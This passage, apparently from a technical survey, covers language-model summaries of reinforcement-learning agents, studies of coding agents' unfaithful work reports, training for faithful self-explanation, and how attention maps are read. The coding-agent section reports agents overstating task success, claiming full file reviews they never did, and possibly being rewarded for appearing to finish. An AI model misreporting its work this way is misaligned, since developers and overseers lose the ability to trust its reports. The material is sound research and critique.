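Six experts, all graduate students who work on reinforcement learning, watched about two minutes of video of an agent and wrote their own summaries of it. Recall is the share of an expert's points that also appear in SySLLM's summary. Precision is the share of SySLLM's points that the expert accepts, including points the expert had not thought of. A partial match counts as half.

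| Agent | Success rate (%) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock, wide view | 93 | 0.687 | 0.864 |
| Unlock, short-sighted | 77 | 0.878 | 0.839 |
| Unlock, random | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 100 | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Lava Gap | 100 | 0.794 | 0.811 |
| Red-Blue Doors | 88 | 0.871 | 0.834 |
| Crossing | 94 | 0.914 | 0.795 |
| Crafter, trained | not applicable | 0.931 | 0.871 |
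| Crafter, random | not applicable | 0.902 | 0.929 |

Both averages are about 0.84. Admoni and colleagues use precision to estimate hallucinations (invented content) and conclude that these were minimal. Their example of a hallucination is the statement that the Crossing agent "frequently checks for walls in its path", which every expert rejected. But an average precision of 0.84 could mean that experts rejected 16 per cent of the points outright, or that they only half accepted 32 per cent. The experts agreed with one another on 70 per cent of judgements. The experts and the model received nearly the same list of things to look for, which probably raised the overlap.

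An expert with two minutes of video can overlook errors that are easy to check against the experiment's settings. The published summary of the wide-view Unlock agent refers to 70 episodes, but the log held 50, and 70 was the maximum number of steps in an episode. The summary also attributes a "limited perception range" to the agent and recommends expanding its field of vision, although the agent could see every cell within 180 degrees in front of it. The prompt may have caused this second error by instructing the model to work out the field of vision and suggesting that the agent might see only part of the grid. The three experts nevertheless gave this summary a precision of 0.864.

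### Preference and identification

Admoni and colleagues also recruited 200 people online and kept 192 after exclusions. The alternative to the text was a video made with HIGHLIGHTS, which selects clips of the moments when a wrong action would reduce future reward the most.

Participants first watched full episodes of an agent and then rated both kinds of summary. They rated the text higher on every question, and 75.5 per cent considered it better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. Several said they learned from it why the agent acted as it did. One wrote that the agent sometimes turned at seemingly random corners in the video and that "the summary explains why". But the language model worked only from captions of the same kind of behaviour, so the reasons it gave were also guesses.

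In the second task, each participant received only text or only video summaries and had to pick the matching agent from three short clips. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). A study of this size could miss a moderate difference, so this doesn't establish that the two formats work equally well. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident than people who watched the video, but not significantly more accurate. The strong preference for text is therefore evidence that people find it clear and convincing, but the study provides no good evidence that it helped them understand the agents better.

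### Situations that never came up

A summary can't describe behaviour that is missing from the log. If a situation arises in a fraction p of episodes, the probability that 50 independent episodes all miss it is

$$(1-p)^{50}$$

With 50 episodes, a situation that arises in one episode in 100 has about a 61 per cent chance of going unseen. With five episodes, as in Crafter, a situation that arises in one episode in ten goes unseen 59 per cent of the time. More episodes help only if they include the right conditions. A car recorded only in dry weather might brake far too late on ice, and a thousand more dry drives would not reveal this.

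A summary may omit a rare situation even when the log contains it. Terra and colleagues found that their explanations matched 67.4 per cent of the agent's actions when they kept only the most frequent 70 per cent of states in each group, and 63.1 per cent when they kept all the states. Rare states blurred the description of the common ones, and they count for little in an average over all recorded states. A reader worried about accidents may care most about the states this procedure drops.

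### Captions and imagined purposes

The language model can use only what the captions report. Suppose a captioner reports the car's distance and speed but not the colour of the light. The log would then show the car sometimes braking and sometimes driving on at the same distance of 20 and speed of 8. An observer reading this log would have to call the policy inconsistent or invent a reason. The same problem could affect summaries of the trained Crafter agent, because the agent acts on images while the language model receives only a list of the agent's possessions, achievements and surroundings. If the agent's network responded to some other feature of the image, the summary could not include it.

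Language models can also attribute intentions to a policy that has none. The random Crafter agent picks each action with equal probability and has no memory, goal or strategy. Its summary nevertheless describes crafting attempts made without "understanding of prerequisites" and a failure to learn from past mistakes. The agent does often try to craft things without the necessary materials, but the rest describes an incompetent player rather than an agent acting at random. Admoni and colleagues had told the model to describe what the agent does consistently "rather than speculating on why it might do so". This summary received the highest precision in the table, so the experts mostly accepted its points.

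### Two policies with the same record

A complete and accurate log can still fit several policies. For example, it could fit both the original driving policy, which subtracts 5 from the margin at a red light, and a cautious one that always subtracts 5.

| Situation | Distance | Speed | Light | Original policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 30 | 8 | green | go (margin 14) | go (margin 9) |
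| Recorded | 40 | 8 | red | go (margin 19) | go (margin 19) |
| Recorded | 20 | 8 | red | brake (margin −1) | brake (margin −1) |
| Recorded | 10 | 8 | green | brake (margin −6) | brake (margin −11) |
| New | 20 | 8 | green | go (margin 4) | brake (margin −1) |

An observer with the four recorded rows might write that the car leaves extra room at red lights. This is true of the original policy and false of the cautious one, but the observer can't tell from the log which policy produced it. The car's behaviour in the fifth situation distinguishes the two policies, because that situation differs from the third only in the light.

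No such test exists for two policies that always act alike but compute their actions differently, like the two sorting programs mentioned earlier. One would have to examine the mechanism to tell them apart.

### Predicting actions in new states

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested explanations on ambiguous cases of this kind. In a simulated search and rescue mission, an engineer moves east under either of two policies, to clear rubble under a Rescue policy or to reach an unexplored room under a Search policy. The policies choose different actions later.

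The method fits a decision tree to the agent's behaviour, extracts the tests that lead to the current action, and gives them to a language model. The tests for the Search policy mostly concern unexplored rooms, which suggests that the agent is ignoring the rubble. The table shows how often the agent's next action was correctly predicted in randomly sampled states. Each value is based on 20 samples.

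| Policy and type of state | With tests from the tree (%) | With examples of behaviour (%) | With neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, ambiguous goal | 90 | 5 | 30 |
| Search, short-term goal | 80 | 45 | 50 |
| Rescue, ambiguous goal | 85 | 80 | 80 |
| Rescue, short-term goal | 40 | 75 | 65 |

The tree helped a lot for Search, but it made predictions worse for Rescue when the agent had a short-term goal. Raw examples were sometimes worse than no information about the behaviour. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) had reported a similar result in 30 explanations, where a few random examples led to more factual errors than no information did. In the later work, people who read the tree-based explanations also predicted the agent's actions more accurately, although they had trouble recognising invented facts.

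These results may overstate how well the method works. The researchers used policies with hand-written rules so that they would know the correct explanations, and a decision tree can copy such rules more easily than it can copy a neural network. Like VIPER, the method has to query the agent in states the tree reaches, which an observer with only a fixed log can't do.

Terra and colleagues convert their explanations into rules and let the rules control the agent. They measured how often the rules matched the original network's actions on the same recordings that produced the explanations, so those figures don't cover new states. Letting the rules control the agent does test new states, because the agent soon reaches some that the original network would not have reached. In the pole-balancing task, rules with two levels per variable matched about 74 per cent of the recorded actions but earned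 only about 15 per cent of the highest recorded reward. In the antenna task, rules that matched 70 to 80 per cent of actions performed almost as well as the original network. A slightly wrong antenna angle can probably be corrected at the next step, but the pole-balancing episode ends when the pole falls.

Reward is an indirect test of an explanation, since rules can earn a high reward even when their actions differ from the network's. A more direct test would compare the actions each summary predicts with the policy's actual actions in states left out of the log, especially states where competing summaries disagree. For the driving policy, running it once at a distance of 20 and a speed of 8 under a green light would rule out one of the two descriptions.

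## Coding agents' reports on their own work

When a coding agent finishes a task, it writes a work report, which is its own account of what it did and established. A developer who hands over a long task rarely retraces every command, so the report is often the only account they read before accepting the work. An agent that resumes the task in a new session may also depend on it. A false claim in the report can then pass into later work without anyone checking it.

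### Claims about actions and claims about reasons

Suppose the coding agent that changed "red" to "RED" on line 4 of the driving policy writes this report: "I changed the comparison on line 4, and the tests pass. The car now brakes at every red light. I made the change because sensor.md lists the colour in capitals."

The run's record is enough to check the first sentence, since it contains both the edit and the test output. A dependency graph could help a reader find the relevant steps. The second sentence is about what the code does, so the reader can check it by running the policy, as with a code summary. It is false, because the car still drives on at a red light when it has enough room.

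The third sentence gives a reason, and the record can't confirm or refute it. The record shows that the agent opened sensor.md before the edit, but it would be the same if the agent had ignored that file and copied the capitals from a test.

### Unfaithful claims in real sessions

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The paper calls a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or don't fully support it. Jacovi and Goldberg's standard instead concerns how a model reached its output.

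To estimate how common such claims are, they drew 500 sessions at random and took one work report from each where possible, which gave 435 reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool output that preceded it, and another verified the labels. They did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had not run a test. Even so, 162 reports (37.24 per cent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

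A report counts among the 162 if even one of its several claims is unfaithful. Yang and colleagues' published accuracy figures for their detector imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful, with nearly six clearly labelled claims per report.

The figure may be too low for these reports, because the researchers left a claim unresolved when its evidence was missing. It may also not apply to other agents or workplaces. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that SWE-chat covers public projects whose developers agreed to share their logs, and that Claude models wrote 94.9 per cent of its annotated responses.

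### What the unfaithful claims were about

Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 sessions, including those in SWE-chat, for points at which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. Of the 16,118 problems they found, 22.58 per cent involved an agent reporting inaccurately on its own work. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although the number of problems per user message fell.

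Yang and colleagues selected cases from this material in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 disputed claims into four categories. The examples in the table are invented.

| Category | Claims | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3 | "The car now brakes at every red light", after a change to one comparison |
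| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3 | "All 12 tests pass", when the output shows 11 passes |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4 | "The sensor's driver caused the fault", when no test isolated the driver |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3 | "The tests pass with the fix", when they ran before the edit |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. In most overstatements of success, the agent claimed to have finished everything when a required part was missing (110 claims), promised behaviour under a condition the code did not handle (71), or treated an intermediate step as proof of the final effect (56).

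In an example of the last form, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that sets up the tables, and assured the user that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent looked at the routine again and found that it discarded every SQL statement it was supposed to execute, because each chunk of SQL began with a comment. The agent had made the edit it described, but the edit had no effect on the problem.

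The 69.3 per cent applies only to claims that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Users can easily notice a false claim that a bug is gone, since the bug is still there, but they may never notice a wrong file count. Overstated success could therefore make up a smaller share of unfaithful claims in general. Yang and colleagues excluded another 56 disputed claims because they could not determine the state of the work from the records.

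Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, so a few long cases raised the averages. These times exclude the gaps before a user's next message, so they don't measure the developer's labour. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28 per cent of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90 per cent of messages sampled from other sessions. Part of the difference probably comes from the software still being broken, which would annoy users even if the agent had reported its work accurately.

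### Detecting unfaithful claims automatically

Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. It receives the report and the record up to that point, picks out the checkable claims, and compares each with the record, using the four categories as a guide. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. They compared the two on 2,356 labelled claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

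| Measure (%) | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98 | 59.71 |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93 | 78.75 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06 | 80.42 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector's largest gain was in recall. It missed 13 per cent of the unfaithful claims, compared with about 40 per cent for the baseline.

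The researchers note that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would inflate its score. The comparison doesn't show how much the categories contributed, because the baseline also lacked the detector's other instructions.

Some disagreements came from how much inference a reader should accept. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The record showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the installation succeeded. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates the file, but FaithDetector flagged it because no later step confirmed that the file existed.

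### Files that agents did not open

In real sessions, it is often unclear what an agent should have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) uses tasks in which the answer is clear from the record. Agents based on 12 recent models had to review a collection of files and report how they had scoped the review. The study counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output.

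Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 per cent of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not disclose the gap. The share of incomplete runs with either kind of misleading report ranged from 59 to 96 per cent across models.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8 per cent, but a developer who read their reports would have known that some files had not been checked.

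These rates come from demanding reviews and probably overstate the problem on ordinary tasks. The researchers used only five scenarios, which they designed to require thorough reading because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish. If a grader reads only the final report, claiming to have finished can earn as much reward as doing the work and takes far less effort. They did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to a similar cause. In response, OpenAI gave o3 impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Its later GPT-5.6 models nevertheless misled the reader in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

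Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents had to build other agents, all nine unsupported final reports claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but a developer with limited time should probably check claims of success first.

An agent can falsely claim success without contradicting its own record. *CodeActionBench* (2026) had agents write code to control a robot and compared their claims with an independent checker's verdict. Three agents wrongly claimed success in 15.0, 34.2 and 26.8 per cent of their failed attempts. They had to judge the outcome from camera images and the robot's state, without seeing the verdict, so some may have misread the scene, whereas an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened can't have made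 that kind of mistake.

### Descriptions of pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, with a description for the people who decide whether to accept it. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) studied 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents and found a serious mismatch between description and code in only 406 (1.7 per cent).

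This figure is much lower than 37.24 per cent mainly because it measures something else. Gong and colleagues did not check individual claims. They gave each pull request a similarity score

$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

where s_s measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code, s_f whether the kinds of file it mentions were among those changed, and s_t whether its language fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch.

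Suppose the agent submits its change to line 4 with the description "Fix: the car now brakes at every red light". The claim is false, but the description should score well because it is short, like the change, mentions no unchanged files, and sounds like a bug fix. The claim about the database tables could also pass, since the agent did change the code it described. A brief but accurate description of a large change could score badly.

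Against human labels for 600 pull requests, the score also missed many mismatches. It detected 54.8 per cent of them, and 74.2 per cent of the descriptions it flagged were mismatched. If these rates held for the whole collection, the true share of mismatched descriptions would be about 2.4 per cent, still far below 37.24 per cent. But the human labels counted a partly mismatched description as a match, whereas Yang and colleagues count any report with at least one unfaithful claim.

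Gong and colleagues classified the mismatches in 432 descriptions that people had judged partly or wholly inconsistent with the code. Of these descriptions, 45.4 per cent claimed changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0 per cent left out significant changes, and 18.8 per cent contained placeholders or generic text.

Reviewers accepted 28.3 per cent of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0 per cent of the others. This difference doesn't show that reviewers noticed the false descriptions and lost trust. GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406 mismatches, and reviewers accepted only 3.4 per cent of those. Some of these requests may have contained no finished work, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". However, requests with a serious mismatch were still less likely to be accepted after the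 researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

### Agents and human authors

Comparisons with human authors also rely on similarity, and the differences are small. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared samples of pull requests from agents and from people. Each pull request contains one or more commits, which are saved steps with their own short messages. Agents' commit messages matched the code slightly better than people's did (a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68), but their descriptions of the whole pull request matched the commit messages slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88). The second measure compares two texts by the same author, so a false claim that appears in both would raise the score.

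*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared descriptions directly with the changed code and found that agents' descriptions matched the code slightly better than people's on all four measures. On one measure, agents averaged 0.936 and people 0.929. The study covered only pull requests that reviewers had accepted, which excludes most of the mismatches that Gong and colleagues found.

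Like BLEU and ROUGE-L, these measures can give a false sentence a high score, and therefore don't show whether agents or people report their work more truthfully. Yang and colleagues did not check developers' own reports against records, so there is no human figure to compare with 37.24 per cent.

### Testing stated reasons

A counterfactual test can check a stated reason that researchers can't check against the record. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for language models. The researcher changes one factor in the input, then checks whether the model's decision changes and whether its explanation mentions the factor.

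In one illustration, a model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and must say why. It answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When a researcher adds that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. Because the added word changed the answer, a faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy, and one that still described Jordan as generous would hide the word's effect.

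For each pair of inputs, let I be 1 if the added factor changed the decision and 0 otherwise, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the factor and 0 otherwise. The faithfulness score, called Phi-CCT, is the correlation between I and M over many pairs. Suppose 50 of 100 added words change the decision, and the explanations mention 40 of those 50 and 10 of the other 50. The score is then

$$\frac{40 \times 40 - 10 \times 10}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 50 \times 50}} = 0.6$$

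A model can't raise its score by mentioning every added word, because it would then mention the irrelevant ones just as often. It scores 0 if it always mentions the added words or never does.

The test treats a factor as irrelevant unless it changes the final decision. In the driving policy, a red light always lowers the margin, even when enough remains for the car to go. In that case, an explanation that mentions the light would describe the computation correctly, but the test would count this as an error. The test also covers only the factor that the researcher added. An explanation could mention "secretly" and still be wrong about everything else that led to the answer.

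### Training models to give faithful explanations

Cheah and colleagues tried to improve these scores in two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They used two kinds of added text, single words such as "secretly" and hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

Researchers first trained Llama and Qwen models on examples to answer yes or no when asked whether the added text had changed their decision. The correlation between these answers and the text's actual effect rose from about zero to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen on single words. But the models still did not mention the influential words when they explained their decisions.

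The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when influence and mention agreed and 0 otherwise. This raised the Phi-CCT score of the explanations to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen on single words. The paper reports scores of 0.664 and 0.607 on hints, the same as for the yes-or-no training, so one pair may be a copying error. Models trained on one kind of added text mostly did not improve on the other.

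It is unclear how much of the gain came from better explanations. The researchers labelled the influential additions before training and did not update the labels as the models changed. A model could therefore earn more reward without explaining itself better, if its decisions drifted towards the old labels. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure the drift. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which reduces the risk of mentioning something irrelevant but leaves out context that a reader may need.

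Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, rewarded a different property, namely whether a model's decision depends on the reasoning it writes beforehand. Their policy, also based on Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. The reward was

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1 + 0.3 \times \text{dep})$$

where dep is 1 if cutting the reasoning short changes the decision, and 0 if it doesn't. A correct decision thus earned 1.3 when the reasoning appeared to matter and 1 when it didn't.

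The added reward did not make the reasoning measurably more faithful. The quality of the decisions hardly changed either. Macro-F1 was 0.549 with the added reward, 0.536 before training and 0.520 after training for correctness alone. These differences were no larger than those between repeated training runs with the same reward.

Mendi and Bent trace the failure to the model's behaviour when reasoning is missing. Without any reasoning, the untrained model spoke at 98.9 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting the reasoning short made the model more likely to speak and often changed a decision to stay silent, regardless of the reasoning's content. Replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions. The policy could therefore earn the bonus because its decisions depended on the presence of reasoning, even if they did not depend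 on its content.

The content of the reasoning did have some influence. Keeping the first half of it brought decisions closer to those made with the full reasoning than filler did. A reward based on that comparison would target the content more directly, but Mendi and Bent have not tested one.

The training method sampled eight responses to each conversation and reinforced those that earned more than the group's average. If all eight made the same wrong decision, they all earned zero, even with the bonus for faithfulness, because the formula multiplies that bonus by zero when the decision is incorrect. The model therefore learned nothing from the cases it got most consistently wrong.

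## What an attention weight measures

Each number in an attention map is an exact value from the model's computation, but it describes only one small step. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether these numbers explain the model's decisions, and *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the debate. Attention maps seem faithful by construction because their numbers come from the computation itself, whereas a model that explains its decision in words produces new text, which may have little to do with how it decided.

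### Queries, keys and values

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the network compares its query with the keys of all the positions it can draw on. It converts the results into weights and adds up the values in proportion to them:

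$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

q is the query, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value at position j, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. The dot product q · kⱼ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The second formula, the softmax, makes every attention weight αⱼ positive and the weights add up to 1.

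Suppose a model processes "light is red" and updates the position of "red", whose query is (1, 1, 1, 1). Since d_k = 4, the model divides each dot product by √4 = 2.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Score | e to the score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| is | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 1) |
| red | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

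The output is about (1.15, 0.58). Researchers would say that "red" attends mostly to "light". The weights don't depend on the values, so a weight carries no information about the vector it multiplies.

Dividing by √d_k keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so with 64 entries a typical dot product is around 8 in size. Two dot products that differ by 8 give weights in a ratio of about 3,000 to 1 without the division, but only 2.7 to 1 with it. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that extreme weights make the network hard to train.

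Models that generate text also use a causal mask, which sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity and their weights to zero. Each position can then use information only from itself and earlier positions.

### Heads, layers and the residual path

One attention head does the calculation above. A layer has several heads, each with its own matrices, so one head may put its weight on "light" while another puts it on "is". Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, each with queries, keys and values of 64 entries. The layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by another learned matrix, the output projection.

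The layer then adds the result to the vector that was already at the position. This addition, called a residual connection, lets information pass through the layer without going through attention. In the example, the weight from "red" to itself is only 0.245, but the residual connection also carries forward the word's whole original vector. Even a weight of zero would not mean that the network made no use of "red" at that position.

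Next, a feed-forward network processes each position separately. In the original design, it expands the position's vector from 512 to 2,048 entries, replaces negative entries with zero, and reduces the vector back to 512. A second residual connection adds the result to the position's vector. Normalisation steps rescale the vectors. The next layer repeats the process with its own matrices, and the last layer's vectors determine the prediction. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, but much of the computation happens in the other steps.

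### What a map displays

An attention map usually shows only a small part of the weights. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads. On a text of 128 tokens, each of its 144 heads computes 128 × 128 weights, which makes about 2.4 million. A map that colours each token once has to reduce these to 128 numbers.

An attention map can show the weights read from a single position, which someone has to choose. For classifiers such as BERT, this is often a special classification token at the start of the text. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) describes that token's final vector as an aggregate summary of the input. For a model that writes text, a natural choice is the last position, which predicts the next token. Reading from another position gives a different map. A map can also show how much attention each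 word receives from all positions, and those totals need not add up to 1.

The map's designer must also choose a layer and a head, or average over several. An average can show a pattern that no head produced. If one head gives "light" a weight of 0.9 and "red" 0.1, and another does the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each, although neither head weighted the two words equally. An average also counts every head equally, even if the output projection shrinks one head's output to almost nothing.

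### Attention rollout

Averaging treats the layers as if they worked side by side, but each one works on the output of the layer before. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace attention back to the input. For each layer, rollout averages the heads' weights into a matrix W and mixes it equally with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual path. It then multiplies the results across all L layers:

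$$A^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,W^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A^{(L)} \cdots A^{(2)} A^{(1)}$$

The entry of R in row i and column j estimates how much of input token j has reached position i. Suppose a model with a causal mask reads two tokens, and the second position always gives the first a weight of 0.6 and itself 0.4. Each layer's matrix is then

$$A = 0.5\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.6 & 0.4\end{pmatrix} + 0.5\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.3 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

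After two layers, the first token's share at the second position is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. After 12 layers, it is 1 − 0.7¹², or about 0.99. The share grows this large because the mask lets information move only from earlier positions to later ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias towards early tokens and recommend correcting for the number of positions each position can attend to.

The two rows of the matrix are also almost identical after 12 layers, so the map looks nearly the same from either position. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, derive a bound on how similar the rows must be and observe them converging with depth in transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements. They caution that this convergence alone is not evidence that a model has learned anything.

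Rollout assumes that the residual path and attention matter equally, all heads matter equally, and information moves in proportion to the weights. It leaves out the values, the output projection, normalisation and the feed-forward networks. It also ignores the model's answer, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. For a network that drives a car, rollout would produce the same map from the same input to explain "brake" and to explain "go".

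In Abnar and Zuidema's own test, a six-layer model predicted whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They replaced one input token at a time and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, these effects had a correlation of 0.71 with rollout and 0.29 with raw weights. However, the first layer's raw weights reached 0.69 without any multiplication. On a larger model that classified film reviews, they compared the scores with input gradients instead, and no method's correlation exceeded 0.14.

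### Weight and contribution

Even within one head, a token with a large weight can contribute little to the output. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, but their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 10. The first token adds a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the output, and the second adds one of length 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. An attention map would highlight the first token, although the second contributes about 11 times as much.

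Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length of what each token adds. They combine the value matrix and the head's part of the output projection into one transformation, f, so that the head's output at position i is

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

where xⱼ is the vector at position j. Their norm-based analysis replaces the weight αᵢⱼ with the length ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖. In the "light is red" example, if we leave out the output projection, these lengths are 0.67 for "light", 0.09 for "is" and 0.69 for "red". The largest contribution thus comes from "red", although "light" has nearly three times its weight.

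Earlier studies had found that BERT puts a lot of attention on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this token contributes little, because its vectors tend to be shortest in the heads where its weights are largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). BERT also reduces the influence of very common words by giving them shorter vectors, and their weights are almost unrelated to their frequency. *Naturalness of Attention* (Saad and Sharma, 2023) reports similar cancellation between weights and vector lengths in the code model CodeBERT.

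The length of a token's contribution is a better guide to its influence than the attention weight, but it ignores direction. Contributions of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) each have length 1, yet they sum to zero. A short contribution can also determine whether a unit in the feed-forward network activates. If the unit activates only when its input exceeds 1.05, contributions of 1.0 and 0.09 in the same direction will activate it together, but the larger one alone will not.

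### Different weights with the same output

If two tokens have the same value vector, a head's output doesn't depend on how the head divides its weight between them. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same output as weights of 0.1 and 0.9, but the two attention maps would highlight different tokens.

The values do not have to be equal for this to happen. Suppose three tokens have the single-number values 0, 1 and 2:

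| Weights | Output |
|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 |

The second token has the largest weight in the first row and the smallest in the third, but the head passes the same output to the rest of the model in both cases.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) proves that, for long texts, different attention weights can generally give the same output. If a head's value vectors have d_v entries and the text has more than d_v tokens, some of the vectors must be linear combinations of others, so weight can be shifted among the tokens without changing the output. The weights must still add up to 1, which removes at most one independent way to shift them, so a text of n tokens leaves at least n − d_v − 1 ways. The value vectors in BERT's heads have 64 entries, which leaves at least 63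 ways for a text of 128 tokens. The weights must also stay positive, which they do if the shifts are small enough.

They propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. The remainder, called effective attention, is (0, 0.2, 0.4) in all three rows of the table. These values add up to 0.6 instead of 1, and in other cases some values are negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose values are never negative and always add up to 1. In BERT's middle layers, effective attention lacks the peak on the separator token that the original weights show, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding.

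The proof means that a different set of weights could give the same head output. Anyone with access to the network can still read the weights it used in a given run. The proof considers only the step that combines the values. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the size of the keys also matters, because the network has to produce its weights from queries and keys. The trained network may therefore be unable to produce some of the alternative sets of weights.

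### Positions that hold several tokens

An attention map labels each position with its input token, but after the first layer the position also contains information from other tokens. In "light is red", an early head may copy information about "light" to the position of "is". If a head in layer 10 then attends to that position, it may be retrieving the information about "light", and the word "is" may not matter.

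Brunner and colleagues estimated how much of the vector at each position in BERT still came from that position's own token. They measured how sensitive the vector was to small changes in each input token and expressed each sensitivity as a share of the total. The median share for the position's own token was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had a larger share than the position's own token at 30 per cent of positions.

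The original token usually remains recognisable, though. A simple learned transformation of the last layer's vectors could identify 93 per cent of the tokens. The label on a map therefore usually describes something at that position correctly, but a head that attends to the position may be using other information there.

### Attention sinks

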